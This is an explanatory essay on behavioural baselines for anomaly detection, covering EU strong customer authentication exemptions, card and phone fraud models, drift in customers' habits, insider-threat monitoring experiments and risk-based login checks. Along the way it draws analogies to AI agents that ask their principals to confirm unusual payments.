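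Nobody assigned payments to these two groups at random. People tend to list payees they know and expect to pay again, while risk analysis also covers purchases from shops the customer has never used. The groups probably differ in their sellers, amounts and customers, and any of these differences could affect fraud.

Comparing fraud in authenticated and exempted payments can be misleading. Authenticated credit transfers had more fraud than exempted ones, but providers typically apply authentication to larger or riskier transfers, which attract more fraud in the first place. The EBA and ECB therefore do not conclude that authentication is ineffective. By contrast, card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate without authentication as with it.

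Fraud across all card payments was 0.033% in 2024, less than half the rate under risk analysis. Much of that gap reflects the difference between shops and the internet, because most card spending takes place in person, where fraud was only 0.007%. The average for all remote card payments was 0.091%, almost the same as under risk analysis, even though providers had selected the payments under risk analysis as low-risk. The remote average includes authenticated payments, which should have less fraud, and payments to sellers outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require authentication and fraud is far more common. These two groups move the average in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

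A provider could measure how much fraud the exemption lets through by taking payments that passed its risk analysis, requiring authentication for a random half of them, and comparing the fraud in the two halves. To learn whether the customer's history helps identify safe payments, the provider could compare its usual risk score with one that ignores that history.

The limits on amount prevent less card fraud than they might seem to. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was about €76, below even the lowest threshold in the annex. A cap of €500 limits what a customer can lose in one payment, but most fraudulent payments are smaller than that. The EBA and ECB suggest that some fraudsters may keep amounts low to avoid detection or authentication.

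Some of the data may also be wrong. Providers classified 26% of the remote card payments made without authentication as outside the scope of the authentication requirement. The EBA and ECB consider that share high enough to warrant investigating whether providers are applying the law correctly.

### When the customer is deceived into paying

Authentication is well suited to stopping the use of stolen card details, which accounted for about 56% of remote card fraud by value in 2024. A thief with the card number usually doesn't also have the owner's phone or fingerprint.

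In most credit transfer fraud, the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment herself. The EBA and ECB call this "manipulation of the payer". It accounted for 65% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Its share of remote card fraud was only about 9%.

Suppose a caller claims to be from Ines's bank and tells her that a criminal has access to her savings. He asks her to move €4,000 to a "safe" account, which is his. Ines opens her banking app, reads the amount and the account name, and approves the transfer with her fingerprint. The phone and fingerprint are hers, and the authentication code is valid only for the payment she approved. Authentication confirms that Ines is making the payment, but it cannot detect that she agreed only because she believed the caller's lie.

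A baseline might do better at noticing the problem, since Ines has never paid this account and rarely sends so much at once. But under Article 18, an abnormal pattern only removes the payment's exemption, so the bank asks Ines to authenticate, and she passes. To protect her, the bank would have to do something else, such as ask what the payment is for, warn her about this kind of call, or delay the transfer. The same problem can arise when an AI agent asks its principal to confirm an unusual act, because the confirmation adds little protection if the principal has been misled about the act.

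The EBA (2025) said when it published the joint report that strong customer authentication remained effective against the frauds it was designed to prevent, but that additional approaches would be needed against fraudsters who manipulate payers.

Deceived customers usually bear the loss. Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38% of losses to card fraud. The EBA and ECB suggest that one reason may be a tendency to treat every authenticated payment as authorised. If so, passing the authentication check may make it harder for a customer to get her money back, even though the check could not have detected the deception.

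### The law in late 2026

The EU is close to replacing these rules. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council formally adopted its position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0. As of 2 November, when Berryman wrote, the regulation still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication before becoming law. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, by the law firm Arthur Cox. That means the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

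The final compromise text, set out in a Council of the European Union (2026) note of 17 April, gives behavioural data a larger role. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the binding articles, call for technical standards that use customers' payment habits. They would let providers process transaction data to detect "atypical behaviour" and keep the data for up to five years after the customer leaves.

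The text also restricts who may see a customer's baseline. Providers would have to exchange certain data when they have good reason to suspect a customer of fraud, but Article 83a excludes behavioural characteristics typical of the payer from this exchange. A bank could therefore warn other banks about a suspicious account without passing on a profile of how the victim normally pays.

The exemption for transaction risk analysis would continue, but its details may change. The EBA would have a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new standards. These must specify when a payment counts as low-risk, which methods and models providers may use, and how to calculate fraud rates. The current regulation leaves the choice of model largely to providers, so the new standards could narrow their discretion considerably. Providers would keep the right to demand authentication even when an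 exemption applies.

For deceived customers, the new duties to monitor payments and act on suspicions are probably more important. The payer's provider would have to monitor a payment before carrying it out, and the payee's provider before releasing the money. The recitals say that if the payer's provider suspects fraud, it should contact her, explain the risks in a way she can understand, and ask for the information it needs to decide whether to refuse the payment. If a provider failed to monitor a payment as required and the payment proved fraudulent, the payer should get a full refund. The recitals also extend refunds to customers deceived by someone impersonating their provider, as in the call to Ines.

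These duties would make a bank responsible for how it responds to a warning from the baseline, which Article 18 does not. They may also produce more false alarms, because a bank that has to refund missed fraud has a reason to question more payments. The recitals mention this risk and include the aim of limiting the effect on legitimate payments.

The UK inherited the 2018 rules when it left the EU, and the new EU regulation will not apply there. In September 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) technical standards set the same three conditions for the exemption in almost the same words. The provider's fraud rate had to be low enough, the payment had to be under a threshold, and the provider had to find no abnormal spending or behavioural pattern.

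## Card fraud models and customers whose habits change

European payment law requires providers to look for abnormal spending but doesn't specify how. Telephone companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when thieves picked up the identification numbers that mobile phones broadcast and programmed them into other phones. The thieves' calls then appeared on the owners' bills. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) describe a system they built to look for these "cloned" phones by comparing each day's calls with the customer's own habits.

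The system needed a separate profile for each customer because a call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but strange for someone who lives in Boston. Single calls varied too much to be informative, so the system judged whole days. It first searched more than 500,000 calls for patterns that distinguished thieves' calls from customers' own, such as calls from the Bronx at night. It then measured how often each customer made such calls during 30 days without fraud. If a customer averaged five minutes a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, a night with 15 minutes scored (15 − 5) / 2 = 5. The system weighted and added eleven such scores, and raised an alarm if the total was high enough.

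In tests that each covered 5,000 customer-days, the system's errors cost an average of $5,403, compared with $6,557 for a combination of the best hand-built methods and $18,111 for raising no alarms. These figures assume that a false alarm costs $5 of an analyst's time and a missed fraud costs 40 cents a minute. Fraud occurred on 20% of the days in the tests, far more than a phone company would normally see. Fawcett and Provost warned that a detector that looks only for heavy use will tend to annoy a company's best customers, which the $5 figure does not account for.

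### What goes into a cardholder's profile

Banks can build similar profiles from card payments. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) used software to generate more than 200 features for each payment at BBVA, a large Spanish bank. Some described the payment itself, including the amount, the time and whether the customer was present. Others summarised the card's history: the average payment and its standard deviation, the usual hour of use, the average time between payments, and the number of different shops, countries and currencies. Other researchers have added features for very recent activity, such as the number of payments on the same day or the time since the last one.

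A payment or phone call can be unusual for a customer without looking like fraud. In *Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, Cahill, Lambert and colleagues therefore scored each phone call by how much more probable it was among fraudulent calls than for that customer. The score is log(*F* / *A*), where *F* is the probability of such a call among fraudulent calls and *A* is its probability for the customer. They noted that the method would also work for credit cards.

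Suppose 1% of Ines's purchases take place between midnight and 5 a.m., compared with 20% of fraudulent ones. A purchase at 3 a.m. then adds log(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3, to the score. Suppose also that 0.5% of her purchases come from baby shops, compared with 0.1% of fraudulent ones. Buying a pram then subtracts about 1.6, even though she rarely shops there, because fraudsters do so even less often.

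This is much better than a rule that questions everything unusual, but it requires a large collection of known frauds. The maker of an AI assistant would need a similar collection of acts that principals did not want, and these vary much more from person to person. No cardholder wants a thief's 3 a.m. purchase, but principals would differ on whether they wanted a monthly transfer to a brother.

### Fewer false alarms at a Spanish bank

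Wedge and colleagues tested their model on 1.852 million past payments. The table compares it with BBVA's existing system and with a version of the new model that did not use the card's history.

| | Good payments flagged | Frauds missed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model without card history | 214,705 | 4,607 | €877,447 |
| New model with card history | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

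The full model raised 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's system and saved about €190,000, while missing almost the same number of frauds. The best evidence for the value of a baseline comes from comparing the two versions of the new model, which used the same learning method. Adding the card's history cut false alarms by 38% and helped the model catch the expensive frauds.

At another threshold, the model raised only 53,592 false alarms, but it missed so many large frauds that the total cost rose to €678,283, well above the cost of BBVA's own system. The researchers solved this by multiplying each payment's fraud score by its amount. The model then flagged more legitimate payments but missed fewer large frauds.

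Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the blocked purchases would go through on a second attempt, and that the bank would lose a fee of 1.75% on the rest. On average, blocking a good €100 purchase therefore cost the bank about 88 cents. This estimate leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's wasted time. A principal choosing a threshold for her own assistant would probably give a false alarm more weight than this.

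All the test payments also came from cards that had been used fraudulently at some point. Fraud made up about 2.3% of the payments on these cards, compared with about 0.014% of all payments in the bank's records. Even so, only about 22% of the payments the model flagged were fraudulent, up from 12% under the existing system. That share would almost certainly be lower across all the bank's cards.

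### How often models flag good payments

Newer models flag far fewer good payments in tests. *SecureBank* (2025) reports a model that flagged 107 of 56,962 payments, of which 76 were fraudulent. It caught 77% of the fraud and flagged 0.05% of the good payments. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports a model that flagged 0.17% of the good payments, and 86% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. But it caught only 28% of the fraud, because its designers set the threshold to meet a limit on false alarms that they had chosen in advance.

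Fraud was much more common in the test data behind these results than in ordinary banking. It made up 0.17% of the payments in the *SecureBank* test and 3.4% in the *Topological Fraud Detection* test. In Ireland, fraud affected about 0.01% of payments of all kinds in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). If the models kept the same detection and false alarm rates at that level of fraud, only about 12% of the payments the *SecureBank* model flagged would be fraudulent, and under 2% of those the other model flagged.

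The Banque de France (2026) reported that card fraud had fallen to a record low of €47 per €100,000 spent, and to €124 for online payments. A bank could achieve such a fall by improving its models or by refusing more legitimate payments, and the fraud rate alone does not distinguish the two.

Estimates of how many customers have a legitimate payment refused come mainly from consultancies and vary widely. Wedge and colleagues quote about one customer in six in a year. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* puts the share at one consumer in 15 for 2017. It is unclear whether refusals became rarer or the estimates measured different things. Because a customer makes hundreds of payments a year, even a tiny false alarm rate per payment can affect many people.

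### Why banks learn about their mistakes late

A fraud model learns from past payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how a system in daily use gets these labels. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and simple rules block obvious fraud. The system authorises everything else, and only then compares each payment with the cardholder's profile. Investigators phone the owners of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a thief has used.

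In this system the profile mainly prevents further fraud, because the first payment has already gone through. An agent following a baseline rule has to decide before it acts, and it has less time and no investigator.

Investigators can check only a small number of cards each day. Most other payments have no label until the cardholder disputes them. If she does not dispute a payment within a set time, such as a month, the system treats it as genuine. The system therefore records a fraud she overlooks on her statement as her own normal behaviour, although agency law does not treat her silence as approval if she did not know about the payment.

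*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in blocking defrauded cards on a real system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days before a payment's true label arrives. A bank may block a card well before it has settled which payments were fraudulent.

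Delays in confirming fraud limit even a good model. *Topological Fraud Detection* simulated ten banks that shared confirmed cases of fraud by organised rings. About 78% of the ring payments took place before any bank had confirmed the ring, and the share rose to 89% when confirmation took seven days.

The labels that arrive quickly are also a biased sample, because investigators check the payments that the model has flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model only on the investigators' recent findings. Given a random fraudulent payment and a random genuine one from the 2014–15 data, it ranked the fraudulent one as riskier 87% of the time, compared with 94% for a model trained on older labels from all payments. The first model did worse on ordinary payments because its training data included so few of them.

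A standard statistical correction for biased samples made alerts less accurate because it gave less weight to the cases that most resembled fraud. Investigators could instead phone some customers at random, but they would then have less time for suspicious cards. An AI agent that learns only from answers to its own questions has a similar problem, because it never asks about acts it wrongly considers normal.

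### How much retraining helps

One possible response to habit drift is to retrain the model every day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested this on more than 75 million online card payments, assuming that investigators could check 100 cards a day. In the tests below, labels for payments that nobody had investigated arrived after 15 days.

| How the model learned | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 |
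|---|---|---|
| Trained once and never updated | 20 | 23 |
| Retrained daily on late labels | 24 | 24 |
| Retrained daily on late labels mixed with investigators' findings | 25 | 25 |
| Retrained daily with correct labels for all recent payments | 27 | 31 |
| Average of two models, one for late labels and one for investigators' findings | 38 | 38 |

A model retrained daily on late labels found only one to four more fraudulent cards per 100 than a model that was never updated. Immediate labels for every payment would have helped more, but no bank can get them. The largest improvement came from training a separate model on the investigators' findings, which the far more numerous late labels otherwise outweighed.

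The results varied a lot from day to day, partly because the amount of fraud did. They also combine the effects of changes in customers' habits and in fraudsters' methods. Still, they suggest that a few recent answers from cardholders can be more useful than a much larger amount of old data. An AI agent can easily collect such answers if its principal reads the questions.

### When everyone's habits change at once

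In the spring of 2020, lockdowns closed shops, restaurants and borders across much of the world within weeks. People who had never bought groceries online began to do so every week, and commuters stopped buying train tickets. A model that compared customers only with their own past would have flagged millions of them as abnormal at the same time, although most were following the lockdown rules.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had earlier tested a milder break of this kind by joining payments from two separate months into ten artificial sequences, each with a sudden change in the middle. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for a model retrained on labels that arrived late, and by 7.7% for the combined model. These figures probably understate the effect of a pandemic, because two months in an ordinary year differ far less than February and April 2020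 did.

A bank can reduce the problem by comparing similar customers with each other. If they all start ordering groceries online in the same fortnight, the change is unlikely to be fraud. The comparison doesn't help when only one customer's habits change, for example because she has moved house.

Banks also need to notice when habits change. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports that they mostly find out when the model starts making more errors. It tried instead to detect changes early by measuring how purchases shifted over three months of Belgian card data. Such measurements need no fraud labels, but *Label-Free Detection* cites evidence that they fail when the payments look the same and only their meaning has changed. Ines's transfers to her brother changed in this way, from wanted to unwanted.

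### How much of the past to remember

A running average is a simple way to keep a baseline up to date. Each week, the new average is (1 − *w*) times the old average plus *w* times the latest week's spending, where *w* is the weight given to that week. Suppose Ines's weekly spending rises from €100 to €200 and stays there. With a weight of 0.1, the average rises to €110 after one week and €119 after two. The gap between the average and her new spending shrinks by a tenth each week, so after *n* weeks the average is 200 − 100 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about €152 after seven weeks.

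The table compares three weights, assuming that the agent asks Ines whenever a week's spending is more than 30% above the average, and that it learns from every week, whatever she answers.

| | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average after 1 week | €105 | €110 | €130 |
| Average after 2 weeks | €110 | €119 | €151 |
| Average after 7 weeks | €130 | €152 | €192 |
| Weeks in which the agent asks | 16 | 8 | 3 |

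If Ines has started buying lunch at work, a weight of 0.3 spares her many pointless questions. But if the extra €100 a week comes from a thief, and she ignores the questions, the agent accepts the theft as normal after three weeks instead of eight. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases from the average alone. A thief could exploit this by raising the amounts gradually.

A rule that measures distance in standard deviations can adapt faster than its designer expects. Suppose Ines's weekly spending had a standard deviation of €10, and the agent updates this figure, like the average, with a weight of 0.1. The first €200 week scores 10, but it also raises the standard deviation to about €31, so the next €200 week scores only 2.9. With a threshold of 3, the agent asks about the first week and then stops asking. Fawcett and Provost avoided this by fixing each customer's average and standard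 deviation after the first 30 days. However, a fixed profile does not adapt to honest changes in a customer's spending.

Cahill and colleagues used a more careful method. Their system learned from calls that looked legitimate and ignored calls that looked very suspicious. It chose at random whether to learn from calls in between, with a lower probability for more suspicious ones. This keeps most obvious fraud out of the baseline, but it can also keep out a legitimate change in a customer's habits. If the agent never learned from weeks it had questioned, Ines's average would stay at €100 and the agent would keep asking about her lunches every week. To avoid this, the agent has to learn from her answer. Once she confirms that her spending has doubled, it can move the baseline to €200 immediately.

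The best memory length also depends on the feature. With a weekly weight of 0.1, a payment made a year ago counts about 0.4% as much as one made this week, so an annual insurance premium would look new every year. A designer can avoid this by keeping a long-term list of past payees alongside a short memory for amounts. Holidays need similar treatment because people buy more than usual and buy different things.

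A model can discount old behaviour by the number of transactions since then instead of the number of weeks. In Cahill and colleagues' system, giving each new call a weight of 0.05 meant that a call made ten calls earlier counted about 60% as much as the latest one. Ten calls might span a day for one customer and two months for another, so old habits stay on record much longer for customers who rarely phone.

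For many customers, a slightly outdated profile is good enough. When Wedge and colleagues calculated their historical features only once every 35 days, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent did not fall, although the estimated savings dropped from about €190,000 to €123,000. But these results average over many cards, most of which probably belonged to people whose lives changed little that month.

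### Illness, a move or a new child

People often need an agent most when their lives are changing. Someone who has just had a baby has little time to compare prams, and someone in hospital may be unable to pay her bills. A person moving house must deal with removal firms, deposits and new suppliers within a few weeks. At such times, people's past behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, and a baseline rule will make the agent ask about many of the tasks they hoped to hand over.

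This is arguably the right result. The agent knows less about its principal's wishes than before, because its old evidence no longer applies, and the new payments are often large. Dealing with a false alarm about a removal firm takes her a minute, whereas a deposit paid to a fake landlord could cost her a month's salary.

This argument is sound for new payments, but a change in someone's life also makes old payments wrong. After Ines moves, the assistant will ask about the van and the new electricity supplier, which she has just arranged, but it will keep paying for the gym near her old flat and the broadband she no longer uses. She forgot to cancel these, and the baseline rule will not question them because they match her record.

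People also pay less attention to each question when there are more of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. It would be better for the agent to ask a few questions about the change itself. When the first payment to a removal firm appears, it could ask Ines whether she is moving, which regular payments should end, and how much it may spend on the move over the next six weeks. Her answers would be standing rules with an end date, and would give the agent authority that her spending history could not.

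Fawcett and Provost mention a related idea from the 1990s of recognising separate "at home" and "travel" states so that a trip would cause fewer false alarms. They knew of nobody who had pursued it. An AI agent could ask its principal which state she is in, but it should verify who is answering, because a thief would also have reason to report a change.

Asking doesn't help if the principal is too ill to answer. She can prepare for this by naming someone who may answer for her and listing the bills the agent should pay in the meantime.

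## Monitoring employees and logins for unusual behaviour

Employers look for misuse of their computer systems much as card issuers look for fraud. Software for *user behaviour analytics* builds a profile of each user's normal activity and flags departures from it. The basic design comes from a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Her model also updates each profile when necessary and uses separate rules to look for known kinds of misuse.

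An employee is an agent of her employer, so these profiles describe the agent's past behaviour, whereas Ines's assistant worked from its principal's. Employers use the profiles to look for *masqueraders*, who use someone else's account, and *insiders*, who use their own accounts for something their employer has not authorised. Detecting a masquerader is a question of identity. *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002) gives an example of an insider: Robert Hanssen, an FBI employee accused of searching the agency's computers for information to sell. An identity check would not have detected such searches, because he was who he claimed to be.

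### From logs to alerts

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes monitoring at an unnamed organisation with about 5,500 computer users. SureView, a commercial program, ran on their workstations and recorded logins, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing, and the files and programs users opened. It logged about 1,000 actions per person per day. The researchers turned the logs into more than 100 features, such as the number of email attachments sent and the share of file operations that involved removable drives. Data protection law may limit what an employer can record.

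They then compared each person's day with the same person's other days that month, with everyone's activity on the same day, or with the activity of a smaller group of colleagues. These comparisons can produce opposite results. Suppose an accountant who usually prints 20 pages a day prints 300 on the last day of the financial year. That is unusual for her, but normal if the rest of the accounts department is doing the same. Comparison with colleagues also provides a baseline for a new employee who has no history, but it can make someone with an unusual job, such as the firm's only translator, look suspicious every day.

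The software can raise an alert whenever a score passes a threshold, or it can rank all the scores and give analysts as many of the highest as they have time to review. A ranking makes the workload predictable, but it puts someone at the top even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Other people's commands in a user's history

In a classic test of masquerade detection, Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. To protect privacy, they recorded only the command names and not details such as file names. They chose 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders.

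Each target's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. The researchers divided the next 10,000 into blocks of 100 and inserted some blocks from the masqueraders. If no masquerader was present, one had a 1% chance of appearing in the next block, and then an 80% chance of staying for each further block. The people running the detection methods did not know how many blocks had been inserted or where.

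The table shows how six methods did, followed by a seventh that Maxion and Townsend later tried on the same data.

| Method | What it treats as suspicious | Masquerade blocks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user and rare among others | 39% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual pairs of successive commands | 69% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Sequences more typical of another user | 49% | 3.2% |
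| Compression | Commands that compress poorly alongside the user's history | 34% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-match | Runs of ten commands unlike the user's earlier ones | 37% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | Commands that the previous command did not predict | 41% | 2.7% |
| Naive Bayes, with updating | A mix of commands more typical of other users | 62% | 1.3% |
| Naive Bayes, without updating | The same | 66% | 4.6% |

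The researchers set a target false alarm rate of 1% for the first four methods, and all four exceeded it. This is a problem for any baseline rule, because a threshold that produces an acceptable number of questions on old data may produce several times as many on new data.

Detection was also slow. With false alarms held at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions within the first 100 commands and 40% to 50% within about 1,000. Schonlau and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by using ordinary users doing ordinary work as the masqueraders. A real intruder might behave more strangely and be easier to notice.

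Updating the profiles improved the uniqueness and hybrid methods, although it risked adding a masquerader's commands to a user's profile. It made the compression method worse, because that method learned only from activity that had raised no alarm. Its profile of normal behaviour became narrower with each update, until the user's ordinary variation began to set off alarms. An AI agent that learns only from acts it did not question could develop the same fault and ask more and more questions about a principal whose habits have not changed.

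### Who is easy to impersonate

Maxion and Townsend's naive Bayes method ignores the order of commands and estimates how likely a block of them would be if it came from the user, and how likely if it came from the other 49 users. Updating the profiles cut false alarms by more than two thirds, but the method also caught slightly fewer masquerade blocks. With updating, it still caught over 50% more of them than the uniqueness method did at a similar false alarm rate.

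They also criticised the original test. Different masqueraders appeared in different users' data, and 21 users had none, so a miss could be due to the method, the victim or the masquerader. Many of each method's successes came from recognising the same masquerader repeatedly. In a second experiment, they therefore tested every user as a masquerader against every other user, which gave 2,450 masquerade blocks per victim. A version without updating caught 63% of these blocks, with 4.6% false alarms.

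The most successful masquerader passed as someone else in 67% of attempts. About 70% of the masquerader's own baseline consisted of sequences of commands that at least nine other users also ran, probably because many of them came from scripts built into the system. The three users who were easiest to impersonate were among the four whose habits were closest to the average. Another user relied almost entirely on three commands, one of which nobody else used, and no masquerader got past that user's profile. A baseline therefore protects people with distinctive habits much better than people with typical ones.

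Changes in users' habits caused most of the false alarms. Four of the 50 users accounted for 60% of them, and one of the four had begun to use commands in a completely different way after the baseline period. Updating that user's baseline helped only partly, because the new habits were common among the other users and made the behaviour look more like theirs. An average false alarm rate can therefore hide how often the system wrongly flags a few users.

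Maxion and Townsend considered even their improved results unsuitable for practical use. Masquerade blocks made up nearly 5% of the test data, so about 70% of the alarms from their better version would have been genuine. If only one block in 10,000 came from a masquerader, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. They also thought a sensible intruder would need far fewer than 100 commands. A preliminary trial with blocks of ten commands caught 50% of masquerades at a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

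### Insiders hidden in a company's real logs

The test by Senator and colleagues was closer to the problem an employer actually faces. A separate team of experts, led by the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on known insider cases and added the corresponding actions to the logs of real employees whose jobs fitted the scenarios. The detection team received the answers only after submitting its results.

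In the main scenario, three employees used instant messages and email to plan the theft of their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company. In September 2012 the inserted activity, including a second scenario about evading the monitoring software, covered 13 employees and 98 *user-days* (one person's activity on one day). In October it covered 6 employees and 44 user-days. Inserted activity appeared on about 0.08% of all user-days.

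One of the best detectors learned which combinations of features were normal. It created artificial days by drawing each feature separately from the real data, so a day might combine one person's printing with another's email. It then learned to distinguish real days from artificial ones, and gave a high score to any real day that resembled the artificial ones. The table lists four detectors and how many of September's 98 inserted user-days each one ranked near the top. The first two rows are versions of this detector.

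| Basis of the ranking | In the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 1,000 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the user's own days | 2 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| Comparison with all users on the same day | 2 | 20 | 26 | 57 |
| Unusual use of files and removable drives | 0 | 17 | 33 | 54 |
| A pattern written for theft led by an ambitious employee | 9 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

The researchers concluded that comparing each user's day with that user's other days worked best, which holds for an employer able to review 5,000 user-days a month. At ten minutes per review, that would take about 830 hours, or five full-time analysts, and would produce one genuine case for every 69 reviews. An employer able to review only 500 would have found nearly seven times as many inserted user-days by comparing each person with everyone else on the same day. This result comes from a single month, so it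 does not settle which comparison is generally better.

The pattern for an ambitious leader did best near the top of the list. The researchers had written it from documented cases before they knew what CERT had inserted. It looked for heavy file activity by a person and their messaging contacts, compared that person with others in similar positions, and counted suspicious phrases in messages. This combined a baseline with an advance decision about what kind of behaviour is harmful. But it missed a third of the inserted days because they did not fit the pattern.

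Having analysts watch for a few obvious warning signs would probably have failed. The detector based on web browsing did little better than chance, because the inserted thefts involved little browsing. In another test, removing 29 features that varied little between user-days lowered accuracy from 97% to 79%, where accuracy is the chance that the detector ranks a random inserted user-day above a random ordinary one. Much of the useful information came from combinations of features that were each of little use alone.

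That measure of accuracy can be misleading. Another detector scored 97% when ranking about 5,500 employees by their activity over the whole of October, but it placed the six insiders inserted into the data between 145th and 354th. An analyst working down the list would have had to investigate 144 innocent employees before reaching the first insider.

### Sixteen months of inserted insiders

The project later covered 16 months of data from September 2012 to February 2014, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios. Goldberg, Young and colleagues report in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that the best detector changed from month to month. The one that compared each user's day with that user's other days ranked first only in the first two months, so those months' results would have been a poor guide for an employer choosing a detector.

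They combined detectors without knowing which was best. The program listed the user-days that at least one detector placed in its top 1%, and started with the detector whose scores best matched that list. It then tried adding the detectors that differed most from the combination so far, keeping each only if the match did not get worse. On average, the combined score came within about 5% of the best individual detector. It also generally did better than patterns written for specific kinds of misconduct, although those patterns often ranked a few of the inserted days very highly.

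On average, the combination ranked a random inserted user-day above a random ordinary one about 85% of the time. A month had about 150,000 user-days, so the average inserted day ranked below about 22,500 ordinary ones. But an investigator may need only one good lead. In October 2012, the month's best detector ranked the top user-day from one group of thieves 13th and the top one from the other group 17th. An analyst spending ten minutes on each user-day would have reached both groups in under three hours and could then have looked at whom the suspects had been messaging.

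Such a lead might also arrive too late. Processing a month's data took up to about 20 days, half of which went to extracting and loading the real logs, and CERT had found that two thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. The system was a research prototype, and a separate version for operational testing produced weekly scores, so a commercial product should be faster. But even a weekly score would usually arrive after the employee had copied the files.

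Results from inserted scenarios apply only partly to real insiders. The ordinary activity in these tests was real, so the number of innocent people near the top of the rankings is fairly realistic. It may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated all real activity as legitimate and would have counted any actual thief among the 5,500 as a false alarm.

The detection rates are less reliable because they depend on what CERT chose to insert. Goldberg and colleagues found considerable variation even between instances of the same scenario. CERT based its scenarios on known cases, and insiders who haven't been caught may behave differently.

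Tests that also simulate the ordinary employees deserve even more caution. Real people change projects, cover for sick colleagues and work late before a deadline, and a simulation that leaves out these events will produce too few false alarms. The PRODIGAL data are also more than a decade old. Employees now keep many files in online storage and have AI agents working in their accounts, so the features that revealed a thief in 2012 may be much less informative now.

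### Asking for more proof at an unusual login

In *risk-based authentication*, an online service asks for extra proof of identity, such as a code sent by email, only when a login differs from the user's past logins. Services use it partly because few people choose to give a second proof every time. In 2021, only about 4% of Facebook users had turned on two-factor authentication, according to *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022).

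Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, developed a method at LinkedIn, the professional network. For each feature of a login, such as the network address or the browser, it divides how common the value is among all users by how common it is for this user. In a simplified form, the risk score is

*S* = [*p*(*x*₁) / *p*(*x*₁ | user)] × [*p*(*x*₂) / *p*(*x*₂ | user)] × [*p*(user | attack) / *p*(user | honest)]

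where *x*₁ is the network and *x*₂ the browser. The last factor compares the user's share of attacks with her share of honest logins. If attackers are equally likely to target everyone, it equals 1 for someone who logs in as often as the average user.

Suppose Ines is such a user. Her home network accounts for 2% of all logins but 90% of hers, which gives a factor of about 0.02. Her browser accounts for 30% of all logins and 95% of hers, which gives a factor of about 0.3. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.007. When she travels, she uses a hotel network that accounts for 1% of all logins. She has never used it before, but the method gives new values a small probability, say 0.1%, so the network factor is 10 and, with her usual browser, her score is about 3. A thief on the same network with a browser that is also new for her might score 100. With a threshold of 20, the service would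 let Ines in from the hotel and question the thief.

If the thief knew which browser Ines uses and copied it, he would also score 3 and get in with her password. If Ines logged in only a tenth as often as the average user, all her scores would be ten times higher, so the service would question her at the hotel. The method reserves more probability for a new address from a user's usual internet provider than for one in a new country, so small changes raise the score less than large ones.

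Freeman and colleagues compared their method with a simple rule that flags any login from a country new to the user. The rule flagged 99% of logins in an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and 3.7% of honest logins. But it flagged only 6.7% of the other known account takeovers, partly because LinkedIn's existing defences already checked the login's country and these attackers had got past them.

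With six months of history and only two features, the new method placed 89% of known takeovers among the riskiest 10% of logins. Questioning all of these would affect nearly one in ten honest logins. The researchers chose the 10% cutoff as a reasonable but arbitrary point of comparison. The test left out accounts with no recent history, which have no baseline to compare a login against.

### How often honest users have to answer

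Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, tested a similar method on 9,555 logins collected over 1.8 years from 780 users of a website for medical students. Most of the students lived in the same city, so their networks looked alike and impostors were harder to recognise.

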